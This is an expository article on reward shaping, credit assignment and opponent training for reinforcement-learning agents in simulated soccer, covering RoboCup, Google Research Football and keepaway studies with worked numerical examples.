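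A good reward was not enough, because the learning algorithm kept pushing action settings beyond the simulator's limits, such as the maximum of 100 for the power of a dash. Hausknecht and Stone tried three ways of keeping the settings within their limits and trained two attackers with each, all on the same reward. Both attackers learned to score under the method that weakened each push near a limit and reversed it beyond the limit. None of the other four could reliably reach the ball. These were clearly search failures, since changing only the algorithm produced attackers that scored.

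Hausknecht and Stone then trained five more attackers with the successful method and gave each of the seven 100 attempts at the empty goal. They compared them with the hand-written attacker of Helios, the team that won RoboCup's 2D simulation league in 2012, and with an attacker that used SARSA, an older learning method, to choose between ready-made moves. Hausknecht gives the full results:

| Attacker | Attempts scored | Average steps to a goal |
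|---|---|---|
| Learned 1 | 100% | 108.0 |
| Learned 2 | 99% | 107.1 |
| Learned 3 | 98% | 104.8 |
| Learned 4 | 96% | 112.3 |
| Helios, hand-written | 96% | 72.0 |
| Learned 5 | 94% | 119.1 |
| Learned 6 | 84% | 113.2 |
| SARSA, ready-made moves | 81% | 70.7 |
| Learned 7 | 80% | 118.2 |

The best learned attacker never missed, while the champion, Helios, occasionally mishit the ball because the simulator adds noise to every action. This is weak evidence that the learned attacker is more reliable. If Helios also had 100 attempts, it missed four times, and when two equally good players miss four times between them, one player makes all four misses about one time in eight. The attacker was also the best of seven, which scored on 93 per cent of attempts on average, slightly below Helios. The evidence that Helios is faster is much stronger, since every learned attacker took at least 45 per cent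 longer.

### Does the reward explain the slowness?

Hausknecht and Stone write that the attackers were rewarded only for scoring and had no real pressure to score quickly. This is hard to reconcile with their own formula, which also rewards progress with the ball and discounts later rewards.

The discount factor determines how much less a later goal is worth. With γ = 0.99, and counting only the 5 for a goal, a player that always scores after 108 steps has a return of about 1.69, while one that scores 96 per cent of the time after 72 steps has a return of about 2.33. Even the SARSA attacker, which missed almost one attempt in five, has a higher return than the slow player, at 1.99. The slow player has a higher return than the 96 per cent scorer only if γ is above about 0.9989. At 0.99 the goal term favours the champion's way of playing, so the slowness would look like a failure of the search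 to find a better policy.

The distance terms do give the attacker one incentive to be slow. If it scores from 20 metres, the ball finishes 20 metres away from it. This subtracts 20 from its reward, and the episode ends before it can earn that back by catching up. An attacker that dribbles the ball over the line avoids this penalty. With distances in metres and no discounting, the long shot earns 60 − 20 + 5 = 45 and dribbling earns 65. With γ = 0.99, dribbling still earns more even if it takes about 30 extra steps. This happens because the potential does not return to zero at the end of the episode, so the distance terms would change the optimal policy.

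Whether it had any effect depends on the unit of distance, which Hausknecht and Stone do not state with the formula. If they scaled distances so that the longest possible distance is 1, a long shot loses a fraction of a point while the goal still earns 5, and the time the shot saves is worth more than that loss. Applying Ng's test to the champion's attacks, with the exact reward and discount factor from training, would show whether there was an effect.

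The attackers faced no defender, which limits how far these results apply to soccer. Hausknecht reports that they could not score reliably against the Helios goalkeeper. He also trained one network on three separate tasks instead of adding the reward terms together. The tasks were moving to the ball, kicking it to the goal, and scoring, and the scoring task rewarded only goals. The network learned to score by reusing the skills from the other two tasks. It needed both skills, and it lost them unless it kept training on those tasks.

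### Google Research Football's checkpoints

The optional *checkpoint reward* in Google Research Football also encourages players to bring the ball forward, but is given in discrete steps. Van Dommele describes the rules in *Enhancing Football Simulation Performance in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen. The game divides the opponents' part of the pitch into ten zones by distance from the goal. A player receives 0.1 the first time in an episode that it has the ball in a zone. If it scores, it also receives 0.1 for every zone whose reward it has not yet collected.

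Each clause prevents an exploit. Without the once-only rule, a player could dribble back and forth across the line between two zones, and ten crossings would earn as much as a goal. If only the ball had to reach the zone, a player could collect the rewards for most zones with one long kick that no teammate receives. Without the extra reward on scoring, a goal from the third zone would earn 1.3 in total and a goal from the tenth would earn 2, so players would have a reason to dribble up to the goal before shooting. The extra reward brings the total to 2 wherever the first goal is scored from.

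The last clause removes the bias between goals but not between goals and failed attacks, because a player that loses the ball keeps the reward it has already collected. Suppose that a player with five zones behind it can shoot now, with a 50 per cent chance of scoring, or dribble safely through the other five zones and then shoot from a bad angle, with a 30 per cent chance. The task reward favours shooting now, by 0.5 to 0.3. Under the checkpoint reward, shooting now is worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and dribbling on is worth 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.80, so the reward slightly favours the worse choice. Without the extra payment, shooting now would be worth only 0.50, so the clause cuts the advantage of dribbling from 0.30 to 0.05.

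Each zone is rewarded only once per episode, and a full match is one episode of 3,000 steps. A team can therefore collect all ten zone rewards in its first good attack and then play the rest of the match for goals alone. A policy that observes only the pitch also has no information about which zone rewards have already been collected. The same run into the penalty area may earn 0.3 early in the match and nothing later, which makes the value of a position harder to learn.

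The game's developers tested the reward with IMPALA and PPO, which adjust the policy directly, and with Ape-X DQN, which estimates Q-values. The checkpoints greatly sped up learning with IMPALA and PPO but made little difference to Ape-X DQN. One possible reason is that Ape-X DQN stores past experience and most often replays the steps where its predictions were furthest off, so it can learn from the same rare goal many times. For PPO, van Dommele quotes the developers' results after 20 million steps against the medium opponent. The team lost by an average of 0.71 goals per match with the goal reward alone and still lost by an average of 0.29 with checkpoints.

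Researchers still use both options. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the checkpoint rewards for an attacker that has to run through defenders and beat a goalkeeper within 200 steps. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately rewards only goals, in short attacking drills with three or four attackers. Goals are much more common in such drills than in a full match, so success there does not show that shaping has become unnecessary. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) combines the two approaches by training sets of policies with different shaped rewards and then continuing with the goal reward alone, so that no bonus constrains the final behaviour. If the second phase lasts long enough, this should undo any change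 the bonuses made to the optimal policy. People still had to step in and tune away particularly bad habits.

### Unintended tactics in Google Research Football

In the best-known exploit in this game, an attacker alone against a goalkeeper kicks the ball out of play instead of trying to beat the goalkeeper. The goalkeeper is the only opponent available to take the throw-in, so it leaves the goal, and the attacker then has a clear shot. The story appears in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a list that DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna maintains. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

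The report is plausible but second-hand. The entry cites a conference presentation by the game's developers but credits the tip to someone else, Michael Cohen, and the developers' paper does not mention the trick. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna's post about the list, shows that it grows through readers' submissions. Its soccer and bicycle entries are not fully reliable. The first repeats the poorly supported story of the vibrating soccer robot, and the second wrongly has Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circling the goal instead of its starting point.

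The game's settings make the trick possible. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024), for example, leaves off the setting that ends an episode when the ball goes out, so play continues with a throw-in. In the practice drills that van Dommele used, the episode ends as soon as the ball goes out, so the attacker would gain nothing by kicking it there. If the story is true, the episode must have continued after the ball went out.

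The trick results from an incomplete objective. It can arise without a shaping reward, because the attacker does score and the reward for goals doesn't require it to beat the goalkeeper, as the designer intended. Ending the episode when the ball goes out is better than penalizing the attacker for kicking it out, since this removes the opportunity and requires no tuning. The trick would rarely help in a full match, where an outfield player can take the throw-in.

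Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, trained a policy from scratch for all the players in full 11-against-11 matches and beat the strongest built-in opponent. A glitch in that opponent's defending led their policies to adopt a "charging" style, in which players run at the goal with the ball. Adding rewards for defensive play did not eliminate this style.

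Charging works well against this particular opponent, so neither the shaping nor the search is at fault. The opponent's weak defence is part of the simulation, and a policy that relies on it is like one that relies on incorrect floor friction. In that broader sense the weak defence is a simulator error, which would explain why changing the reward did not help. A small bonus for defending gives a player little reason to give up a run that nearly always ends in a goal.

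Strong policies also make mistakes that no reward encourages. The TiZero system learned the full game from increasingly difficult practice scenarios, matches against itself and shaped rewards. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that TiZero's players score unforced own goals, pass to offside teammates and shoot from very narrow angles. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* finds such faults by searching for player and ball positions from which TiZero does worse than another policy. In one case, TiZero is about to pass to a clearly offside player, and the other policy does not make that pass.

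This comparison is close to Ng's test. An own goal reduces the task reward by a full point, so a policy that avoids it from the same position would earn more. These own goals are therefore search failures, probably because training seldom reached those positions. They are also hard to find by watching ordinary matches, probably because the positions are rare there too.

### Rewards from match statistics

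Designers can use detailed records of where professional players pass and score instead of guessing which positions are valuable. Van Dommele used 474 passes that led directly to goals in the English and French top divisions in the 2015/16 season to make two maps of the pitch, one showing where such passes tend to start and the other where they tend to end. A player with the ball received up to 0.001 per step for being in a good starting area, and up to 0.1 when the ball went from one teammate to another in a good end area. The reward for a goal remained 1.

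The new reward did better than the built-in goal reward in small drills but worse in full matches. In a drill with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, PPO reached an average goal difference of 0.53 after a million steps, compared with 0.09 in the developers' results with the goal reward. In two counterattack drills the new reward produced 0.09 and 0.03, while the goal reward did not get above zero. In full matches against the medium opponent, the team lost by an average of 1.29 goals, which is worse than the developers' results with either of the built-in rewards. But van Dommele could run only 5 million training steps, compared with the developers' 20 million, so the full-match result is weak evidence about the reward. The gain in the three-attacker drill is large, though van Dommele compared his own runs with published figures and did not retrain the goal-reward players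 on the same setup.

Attackers could also exploit this reward. Two of them in the best finishing area could pass to each other every ten steps and collect 0.1 each time. At van Dommele's discount factor of 0.993, doing this for all 400 steps of a drill would be worth about 1.4, more than an immediate goal. He does not report that his players did so, and a defender and a goalkeeper would make it difficult to sustain. Using the same maps as a potential would prevent the exploit.

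### Rewards from vision and language models

In *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used English sentences to define their potentials. Their program draws the state of the match as a diagram, with blue and red circles for the teams and a black one for the ball. It passes the diagram to CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which rates how well a sentence such as "the blue team is performing a coordinated attack" fits the picture, and this rating is the potential Φ. The method avoids the two common mistakes in programming a potential, because the shaping reward includes γ and the potential is zero at the end of an episode.

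Ma and colleagues wrote a list of seven sentences about matters such as attacking, passing and keeping formation, and the language model only chose among them. At six evenly spaced points in training, the model, a larger one that accepts video and text, received a replay of the latest match and the record of the last potential, then chose the next sentence. In the exchange they print, the model switches from attacking to formation.

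Ma and colleagues tested the method in 11-against-11 matches with a task reward only for goals and about 28 million steps of training. It reached a higher win rate than three standard algorithms against both the easy and the hard opponent, though the results appear only as curves. Most of the other methods learned faster at first against the easy opponent, but they stopped improving after about 15 million steps against the hard one. In their teams, one player dribbled towards the goal while the others ran to the sideline or gathered in a corner, whereas the team trained with shaping passed more. Since shaping with a potential leaves the best policies unchanged, the other methods most likely settled on lone dribbling because they failed to find a better policy.

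Two further experiments support this reading. Ma and colleagues tried three weights for the shaping reward, and a weight of 0.5 won more often than either 0.1 or 1. They also trained each team with a single fixed sentence, and the teams developed different styles. The attacking sentence led to many shots, and the dribbling sentence led to many completed passes. In theory, neither the weight nor the sentence affects which policies are best, so training must have stopped well short of the best policy, at a point influenced by the shaping.

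This also limits the method's usefulness to a designer who wants human-looking soccer. Ma and colleagues present it as a way to align policies with human common sense, but the style might disappear with much longer training. If the designer wants passing for its own sake, that preference belongs in the task reward, as does a penalty for jerky movement.

Ma and colleagues also built a potential from match statistics, using data from the 2018 World Cup. It was based on *expected threat*, an estimate of the chance that possession at a given spot will lead to a goal within the next few actions. The team trained with it did no better against the hard opponent than the standard algorithms. However, this potential had a weight of 0.02, compared with 0.5 for the CLIP potential. Expected threat is a probability, so the weighted potential could never be worth more than 0.02 of a goal, and the experiment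 hardly tested whether match data can help.

Most researchers with professional match data now use it to evaluate real players instead of training simulated ones. *Expandable Decision-Making States for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in Soccer Tactical Analysis* (2025) and *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) both do this, and both note that policies trained in simulation do not necessarily play like professionals. This difference is also a reason for caution when using professional data to train simulated players. A spot from which professionals often create goals is valuable partly because of how their teammates and opponents move, and simulated players may move quite differently.

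## Rewarding several players as a team

Much of what a player does affects the score only through other players. A forward who draws two defenders away may create a goal without touching the ball. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each player's actions contributed to a later reward, and Song and colleagues list it among the main difficulties of the full 11-against-11 game. A designer can give every player the same reward when the team scores, but this does not show which players helped. The designer can instead reward each player for its own part in the goal, but this can make teammates compete with each other.

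### Shared and individual rewards

Suppose an attack ends in a goal 5 per cent of the time, and a better choice by the striker would raise this to 15 per cent. The striker needs about 70 attacks with each choice to detect the difference from results alone, at two standard errors. A full-back whose better run raises the chance from 5 to 6 per cent needs about 4,200 attacks with each. The full-back receives the same reward for goals it helped to create and for goals scored in spite of it. Its teammates are also learning, so the results of its early attacks soon become out of date.

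A player that learns quickly can also hold back a slower one. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) cites Hausknecht's observation that one player may learn a reasonable policy before its teammate does. The teammate's experiments then tend to interfere and lower the shared reward, so the teammate learns to stop experimenting.

Individual rewards give a clearer signal, but they can change which choice is best. For example, two attackers, A and B, each receive 1 when their team scores. A has the ball and can shoot, with a 30 per cent chance of scoring, or pass to B, which leads to a goal 50 per cent of the time. The attack then ends. The table shows what each choice is worth to A under three rewards.

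| Reward | A shoots | A passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a team goal | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus 1 for scoring it | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus 1 for scoring it or making the last pass | 0.60 | 1.00 |

With the bonus for its own goals, A should shoot, and the team scores three goals in ten attacks instead of five. A bonus of b makes shooting worth 0.3 × (1 + b) to A and leaves passing at 0.5, so shooting is worth more once b is above two thirds. The bonus has changed the optimal choice, so more training would only make A more certain to shoot.

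An equal bonus for the last pass fixes this case but fails in another. Suppose A could instead pass to a third player, C, who would set up B for a 60 per cent chance. A would receive no bonus for that goal, so passing to C is worth 0.60 to A, while the direct pass is worth 1.00. A therefore chooses the direct pass, even though it leads to fewer goals.

### Keepers that share a clock

Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann (2005), in *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway*, used a frequent reward that still gives teammates the same aim. In their basic game, three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers in a 20 by 20 metre square. The episode ends when the takers win the ball or it leaves the square. The keeper with the ball decides whether to hold it or pass to a particular teammate. The other keepers follow fixed rules for fetching the ball or finding open space, and the takers also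 follow fixed rules. Each keeper learns separately and cannot share its experience.

A keeper's reward for a decision is the number of time steps, each a tenth of a second, until its next decision or the end of the episode. Rewards are not discounted. A keeper that passes and gets the ball back four seconds later receives 40, the same as if it had held the ball for those four seconds. If the passer never gets the ball back but the team keeps it for another eight seconds, the passer receives 80.

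A keeper's rewards from any decision onwards therefore add up to the time left in the episode, whichever teammates have the ball. If each keeper were rewarded only for its own time on the ball, it would lose reward with every pass. The learned keepers outperformed benchmark policies including choosing at random, always holding the ball and a hand-written rule. The method also worked on other pitch sizes and with more players.

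Arai, in *Effects of Shaping a Reward on Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, examines whether a different reward could produce better teamwork in the same game. One option is to penalize keepers for losing the ball, much as a single learner balancing a pole receives a penalty when the pole falls. With several keepers, it is harder to decide which one to penalize. The fault may lie with the keeper whose pass was intercepted, the teammate that failed to get free, or the one that had earlier passed the ball into a crowded corner. Rewarding each keeper for time also has a problem, because it does not always lengthen the team's possession.

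In Arai's experiments, the choice of reward strongly affected how the keepers behaved. Arai concludes that a well-chosen individual reward encourages cooperation more than a shared one, but that a badly chosen one does worse. The pass-or-shoot example is consistent with the second conclusion. A designer who does not know how much each player contributes has good reason to start with a shared reward.

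### Takers that decide together

Only one keeper makes a decision at a time, so learning to keep the ball is close to a problem with a single learner. Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) make this point in *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway* and instead train the takers, who all decide at the same time whether to tackle for the ball or mark a particular keeper. Without shaping, two of these takers won the ball from three keepers after an average of 4.8 seconds on the 20-metre square, faster than two earlier kinds of learning taker.

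Devlin and colleagues then added potential-based rewards. One encouraged the takers to spread out and was the same for all of them. Another encouraged one taker to tackle and the others to mark, and a third combined the two. The rewards did not fix these roles, so the designated tackler could still learn to mark when that worked better.

A reward for tackling depends on the action as well as on the situation, so it needs a potential of the form Φ(s, a). An ordinary potential lowers the values of all actions in a state equally, but this one lowers each action's value by that action's own Φ(s, a). The player must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing its actions, or the shaping can change which action looks best.

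On a larger pitch of 50 by 50 metres, shaping helped the takers reach a stable way of playing with less training, both with two takers against three keepers and with three against four. Each plotted curve averages at least 25 training runs. With three takers against four keepers, shaping also improved the final play, but by less than 8 seconds, since all the plotted averages lie between 20 and 28 seconds. Devlin and colleagues chose these two graphs as illustrations, but they report similar benefits with three takers against four keepers and four against five, on pitches of 40 and 50 metres. They add that a misleading potential could have made the final play worse.

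A single learner that trained for long enough would reach an equally good policy with or without a potential, so the theory for single learners does not explain the lasting difference between the teams of takers.

### What a potential guarantees to a team

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged in games with several learners. Each player i may have its own potential Φᵢ, as long as that potential is zero in terminal states.

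The proof extends the one for a single learner. In state s, shaping lowers player i's value for every combination of the players' actions by the same amount, Φᵢ(s). Player i can therefore gain by changing only its own policy after the shaping if and only if it could before. Lu and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping reward that does not come from potentials may change the equilibria of some game. The bonus a player gets for goals it scores itself changes them in the pass-or-shoot example.

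A game can have several equilibria, and some can be much better for the team than others. In the next table, player A has the ball and can pass or shoot, while player B can run into space or stay near the ball for a rebound. Each entry is the chance of a goal, and both players receive the same reward.

| | B runs into space | B stays near the ball |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A shoots | 0.2 | 0.3 |

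There are two equilibria. In one, A passes and B runs, and the team has a 50 per cent chance of scoring. In the other, A shoots and B stays near the ball, and the chance is 30 per cent. From this second equilibrium, the chance drops to 10 per cent if only A switches to passing, and to 20 per cent if only B starts to run.

Which equilibrium the players reach depends on how they behave early in training. Passing is better for A only if B runs more than 40 per cent of the time, and running is better for B only if A passes more than 20 per cent of the time. Suppose that at first B runs in a quarter of attacks and A passes in a tenth. Shooting is then worth 0.275 to A and passing 0.20, while staying is worth 0.28 to B and running 0.23. Both players move towards the worse equilibrium, because as A shoots more, B has more reason to stay, which in turn gives A more reason to shoot.

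If B is given a potential of 0.2 for being in open space, it gains 0.2 when it runs and loses 0.2 when the attack ends, so the total value of running is unchanged. Early in training, however, B has not learned to expect the loss, so it may run more often. If B runs in half the attacks, passing becomes better for A, at 0.30 against 0.25. Once A passes more than a fifth of the time, running is better for B even without the potential, and the pair reaches the equilibrium worth 0.5. A potential for being near the ball could have the opposite effect, preventing a pair from learning to pass when it otherwise would have.

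This would explain how shaping changed the takers' final play. It may also explain why a potential led to more passing and less lone dribbling in Ma and colleagues' 2025 experiments. Dribbling alone is sensible when nobody is in position to receive a pass.

Settling on the worse equilibrium is a search failure, because a better set of policies would earn the team more of the same reward. More training may not help, since neither player gains by experimenting alone. Ng's comparison with hand-written play can also mislead here if the designer replaces only A with a hand-written passer. The team's chance of scoring then falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and passing looks like a mistake. The designer has to replace both players to see that the learned pair could do better.

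### Evolving the weights of the rewards

In the 2019 study, Liu and colleagues rewarded simple individual actions rather than teamwork, and used match results to set how much each reward counted. Two teams of two played in a physics simulator. Each player was a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head, and could accelerate, turn, jump, and kick the ball by spinning. A match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

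In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to players with human-like bodies. The players learned to move by imitating recordings of people, then practised four drills, including dribbling and shooting, before playing matches.

| | 2019 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Controls per player | 3 | 56 |
| Goals | Separate rewards for scoring and conceding | The same |
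| Approaching the ball | Speed towards the ball, never counted below zero | Speed towards the ball, only for the team's nearest player |
| Moving the ball | Ball's speed towards the opponents' goal | The same |
| Agents in the population | 32 | 16 |

In both studies, each agent learned by reinforcement learning from a weighted sum of these rewards. Each reward had its own discount factor, so an agent could plan far ahead for goals but only a moment ahead when running to the ball. The 2019 study also tested versions with a single discount factor. A second, slower process called *population-based training* adjusted the weights, discount factors and other settings.

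In 2019, the program picked four agents at random from the 32 for each match. It gave every agent an Elo rating, a measure of strength based on match results that is also used in chess. From time to time, it compared an agent with another picked at random. If the first agent's expected win rate against the second was below 47 per cent, the program replaced the first agent's neural network with a copy of the second's, and copied each of the second's settings with a probability of one half. Each of the first agent's settings then had a one-in-ten chance of a random change of about a fifth of its value.

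An agent that stays near the ball to collect bonuses can have a high shaped return, but it loses matches, so its settings tend to disappear from the population. This selection matters because the 2019 bonus for approaching the ball, like Randløv and Alstrøm's reward for riding towards the goal, has no matching penalty for moving away.

The weight on approaching the ball soon fell relative to the other weights. The penalty for conceding a goal shrank towards zero at first and grew again near the end of training, so the agents learned to score before they learned to defend. The discount factors for goals and for moving the ball forward rose, so the agents planned further ahead for these rewards. They came to consider mainly short-term rewards for approaching the ball.

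Play changed along with the weights. At first both teammates ran straight at the ball, and they were less and less often at least 5 metres apart. Later they spread out again and ran at the ball less directly. Passes stayed about as frequent overall, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over that distance. Liu and colleagues also placed a player with the ball behind two opponents and put a teammate on one side or the other. After 5 billion training steps the player always dribbled. After 80 billion it tried to pass, choosing the direction based on where the teammate was, and in one example it got the ball back.

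These results show that teamwork can develop without a reward for it, but not how much the evolving weights contributed. Every version with shaping rewards also evolved, and none kept its shaping weights fixed while the networks continued to compete. Stronger opponents alone might have made ball chasing a losing tactic.

### Humanoid teammates and two extra rewards

The 2021 reward for approaching the ball went only to the nearest player on each team, so a teammate farther away earned nothing for running towards it. Both players still crowded round the ball during the first day of training. The reward may have contributed, since the farther player could start earning it by overtaking its teammate.

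Liu and colleagues measured the division of labour between teammates. The score is 0 if both teammates are within 2 metres of the ball whenever one is, and 1 if they are never both that close. It fell at first but eventually rose above 0.85. After 80 billion steps, or six weeks of training, 6 per cent of touches were passes of at least 5 metres, and about 40 per cent of those passes went more than 10 metres.

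They also measured how much a player's choice of action changed when they moved one object to a random position. Moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate after about five hours of training, but less than 5 times as much by the end. The evidence for deliberate passing is weaker. In a test with a teammate on one wing, the player with the ball kicked it towards that wing 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

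In an ablation, Liu and colleagues tested whether direct rewards for teamwork would help. They trained three populations with the standard rewards and three with two additional ones, which rewarded a player for kicking the ball towards its teammate and the team for spreading out to control more of the pitch. The players with the extra rewards performed well but generally worse than the standard ones. Their average ball speed towards the opponents' goal was about 30 per cent lower, and most other measures of their play hardly changed. Three more populations had the drills but only the rewards for scoring and conceding. They learned to score but moved slowly and could not get up after a fall.

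Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards conflicted with the existing ones, and that a population of 16 was too small to tune so many settings. Both explanations are plausible. Players earn the reward for kicking towards a teammate even when a shot would be better, which changes the optimum. The second process could have corrected this by reducing the two new weights almost to zero, leaving nearly the same reward as the standard players had. It did not correct the problem well enough, so the search for good weights also failed.

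The 2019 settings may explain why such tuning is slow. If a random change reduces a weight by a fifth, it takes ten such changes in a row to bring the weight down to about a tenth of its original value, and each copy has a one-in-ten chance of changing it. Population-based training can remove a harmful weight, but a designer still has good reason to give it few weights to tune.

### Defenders and the space behind them

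Gu, De Silva and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Contextual Information through Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Learning*, had more success with a reward for controlling space. They trained four defenders against six built-in attackers in Google Research Football. They kept the goalkeeper still on the line because an active one could save a shot and hide a defensive mistake. An episode ended with a goal, a foul or the ball going out.

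Their learning method, Value Decomposition Networks, assigns credit without individual rewards. It gives each player its own estimate of how good an action is, then trains the sum of these estimates to predict the team's reward. A sum cannot represent every kind of teamwork. In the table for A and B, the two diagonals add up to 0.8 and 0.3, because a pass is useful mainly when B runs. The totals would be equal if each entry were the sum of one number for A's choice and one for B's.

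Gu and colleagues supplemented the goal difference with a reward based on two models from sports analysis. One estimates the chance that the attackers would control the ball at each point on the pitch, and the other estimates how valuable possession is there. Multiplying the two estimates at each point and summing over the pitch gives a measure of danger, and the defenders received more reward when it was low. Every defender still received the same reward, but at every step instead of only after a goal.

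Gu and colleagues trained five teams with this reward and five without it, for 2 million steps each, and tested each on 32 episodes. These are the average goal differences:

| Built-in attackers | With the added reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| Medium | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Easy | −0.07 | −0.12 |

In one illustrated episode, the defenders trained without the added reward all ran at the player with the ball. An attacker moved into the space behind them, received a pass and had a clear run at goal. Defenders trained with the reward did not rush forward like this. A single episode is weak evidence about tactics, but the difference in goals against the hard attackers is large.

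The added reward depends on the current danger rather than the change in danger, which may have an unwanted effect. If the reward acts as a penalty at each step, a defender can stop the penalties by committing a foul, because a foul ends the episode. Using the danger measure as a potential would remove that incentive.

### Possession, passing and roles

Results from full matches give less support to the idea that dividing up a shared reward solves the problem. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* compares seven learning algorithms, all trained on goals plus the checkpoint reward. QMIX and QPLEX, which combine the players' separate value estimates into one for the team, won no 11-against-11 matches. The other five, which adjust the policy directly, won between 45 and 60 per cent. Independent learners won 53 per cent, while a similar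 method whose value estimates used information about the whole match won 45 per cent. The best method used a single network that received every player's observations and chose all their actions.

This comparison does not isolate credit assignment, because QMIX and QPLEX also differ from the other five in how they learn. In all the successful teams, one key player took the shot while teammates distracted the opposing defenders, and the team's own defenders moved up together to catch opponents offside. The study describes more passing between teammates as a goal for future work.

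To get a wider range of styles, the study trained groups of policies with different rewards. Song and colleagues had used varied shaping for the same reason, since policies that continue training from one another tend to play alike. The full list of additional rewards is:

| Reward | What it pays | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | A penalty that grows with a player's distance from the ball | Pressing |
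| Goal difference | The final goal difference | Attacking |
| Possession | 1 for gaining the ball, −1 for losing it | Keeping the ball |
| Passing | 1 for a completed pass, −1 for a failed one | Accurate passing |
| Assist | 1 for a pass that leads directly to a goal | Creating goals |
| Role | For example, half the penalty for conceding to forwards and half the reward for scoring to defenders | Keeping formation |

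None of these gives a reward for distance between teammates. The study links only the distance reward to a particular style of play, in which all the outfield players (four in the small game, ten in the full one) grouped together and chased the ball. This is unsurprising given the size of the penalty for being away from the ball. Its weight was 0.1, so a player 0.2 units from the ball loses 0.02 per step. At a discount factor of 0.995, which the study used for its full-match comparison, staying at that distance indefinitely adds up to a discounted penalty of 0.02 / 0.005 = 4, equal to conceding four goals at once.

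The teams that passed most began differently, as opponents trained to find weaknesses in another policy. The study selected them for further training because they had learned to pass well, so it is hard to attribute their style to the passing reward.

The role reward can keep players in formation but worsen the team's goal difference. Suppose that when a defender joins an attack, the chance of scoring rises by 0.10 and the chance of conceding by 0.08. The move is worth 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 to the team. A defender that receives only half the reward for a goal values it at 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03, so it stays back even though joining the attack would help the team. A forward that receives only half the penalty for conceding would value the same move at 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06.

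The passing reward is easier to exploit than the possession reward. A player that repeatedly gains and loses the ball receives 1 and −1 in turn, so it can't build up a large total. A completed pass earns 1 every time, with no offsetting penalty. Two players that pass safely to each other earn as much from each pass as from a goal and have little reason to attack.

In the final phase, the study kept only the reward for goals, to avoid constraining play. This also removed the role reward's bias against useful runs by defenders and the incentive to pass for its own sake. People still chose which policies to carry forward, so the results do not show the effect of the reward change alone.

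In the 5-against-5 game, players rewarded only for goals from the start learned to keep the ball but did not move forward or attack. The study suggests that they rarely discovered how to score and conceded early, which made cautious play look best. The problem was smaller with eleven players a side, perhaps because a larger team was more likely to score by accident. Early shaping rewards gave the players skills that training on goals could then refine.

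## Training against opponents

An attacker rewarded for goals can learn different things depending on who is defending. Against a goalkeeper that has fallen over, nearly any shot on target scores, so the attacker has no reason to aim for the corners. Against a fixed script, the best policy is to repeat whatever the script fails to stop, such as the charging runs that beat the built-in team in Google Research Football. When the attacker trains against a copy of itself, the opponent's policy changes whenever the attacker's does.

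A penalty kick is a numerical example of this effect. The table gives the chance of a goal, with left and right from the kicker's point of view.

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Kicker shoots right | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A kicker trained against a goalkeeper that always dives left learns to shoot right and scores 80 per cent of the time. If the goalkeeper always dives right, the kicker learns to shoot left and scores 90 per cent of the time. Both kickers have found the best policy for their reward and opponent, but both are predictable. Against a new goalkeeper that learns their habits, the kicker that shoots right scores 40 per cent of the time and the one that shoots left scores 30 per cent.

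A kicker that randomly shoots left in 40 per cent of its kicks scores 60 per cent of the time, whichever way the goalkeeper dives. No kicker can guarantee more, because a goalkeeper that randomly dives each way half the time concedes 60 per cent of kicks against any kicker. These two policies together form the game's equilibrium.

### Littman's grid soccer

In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman (1994) reduces soccer to two players on a 4-by-5 grid. On each turn, both players choose to stand still or move one square north, south, east or west, and the program carries out their moves in random order. A player that tries to enter the other's square stays where it is, and the other player gets the ball. A player scores a point by carrying the ball into the goal. Both players then return to their starting squares, and one of them, chosen at random, gets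 the ball. The discount factor is 0.9.

Under these rules, a good way to defend is to stand where the attacker is about to move. In one position that Littman illustrates, the defender can forever block an attacker that always makes the same choice, but an attacker that chooses at random between standing still and moving south will eventually find an opening.

Ordinary Q-learning cannot find such a policy, because it picks the single action with the highest value in each state and treats the opponent as part of the surroundings. Littman's method, minimax-Q, stores a value Q(s, a, o) for each combination of the player's action a and the opponent's action o. It then looks for the probabilities π(a) that give the best result against the opponent's most damaging reply:

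V(s) = max over π of [ min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o) ]

For the penalty kick, this calculation gives the 40 per cent mixture and a value of 0.6.

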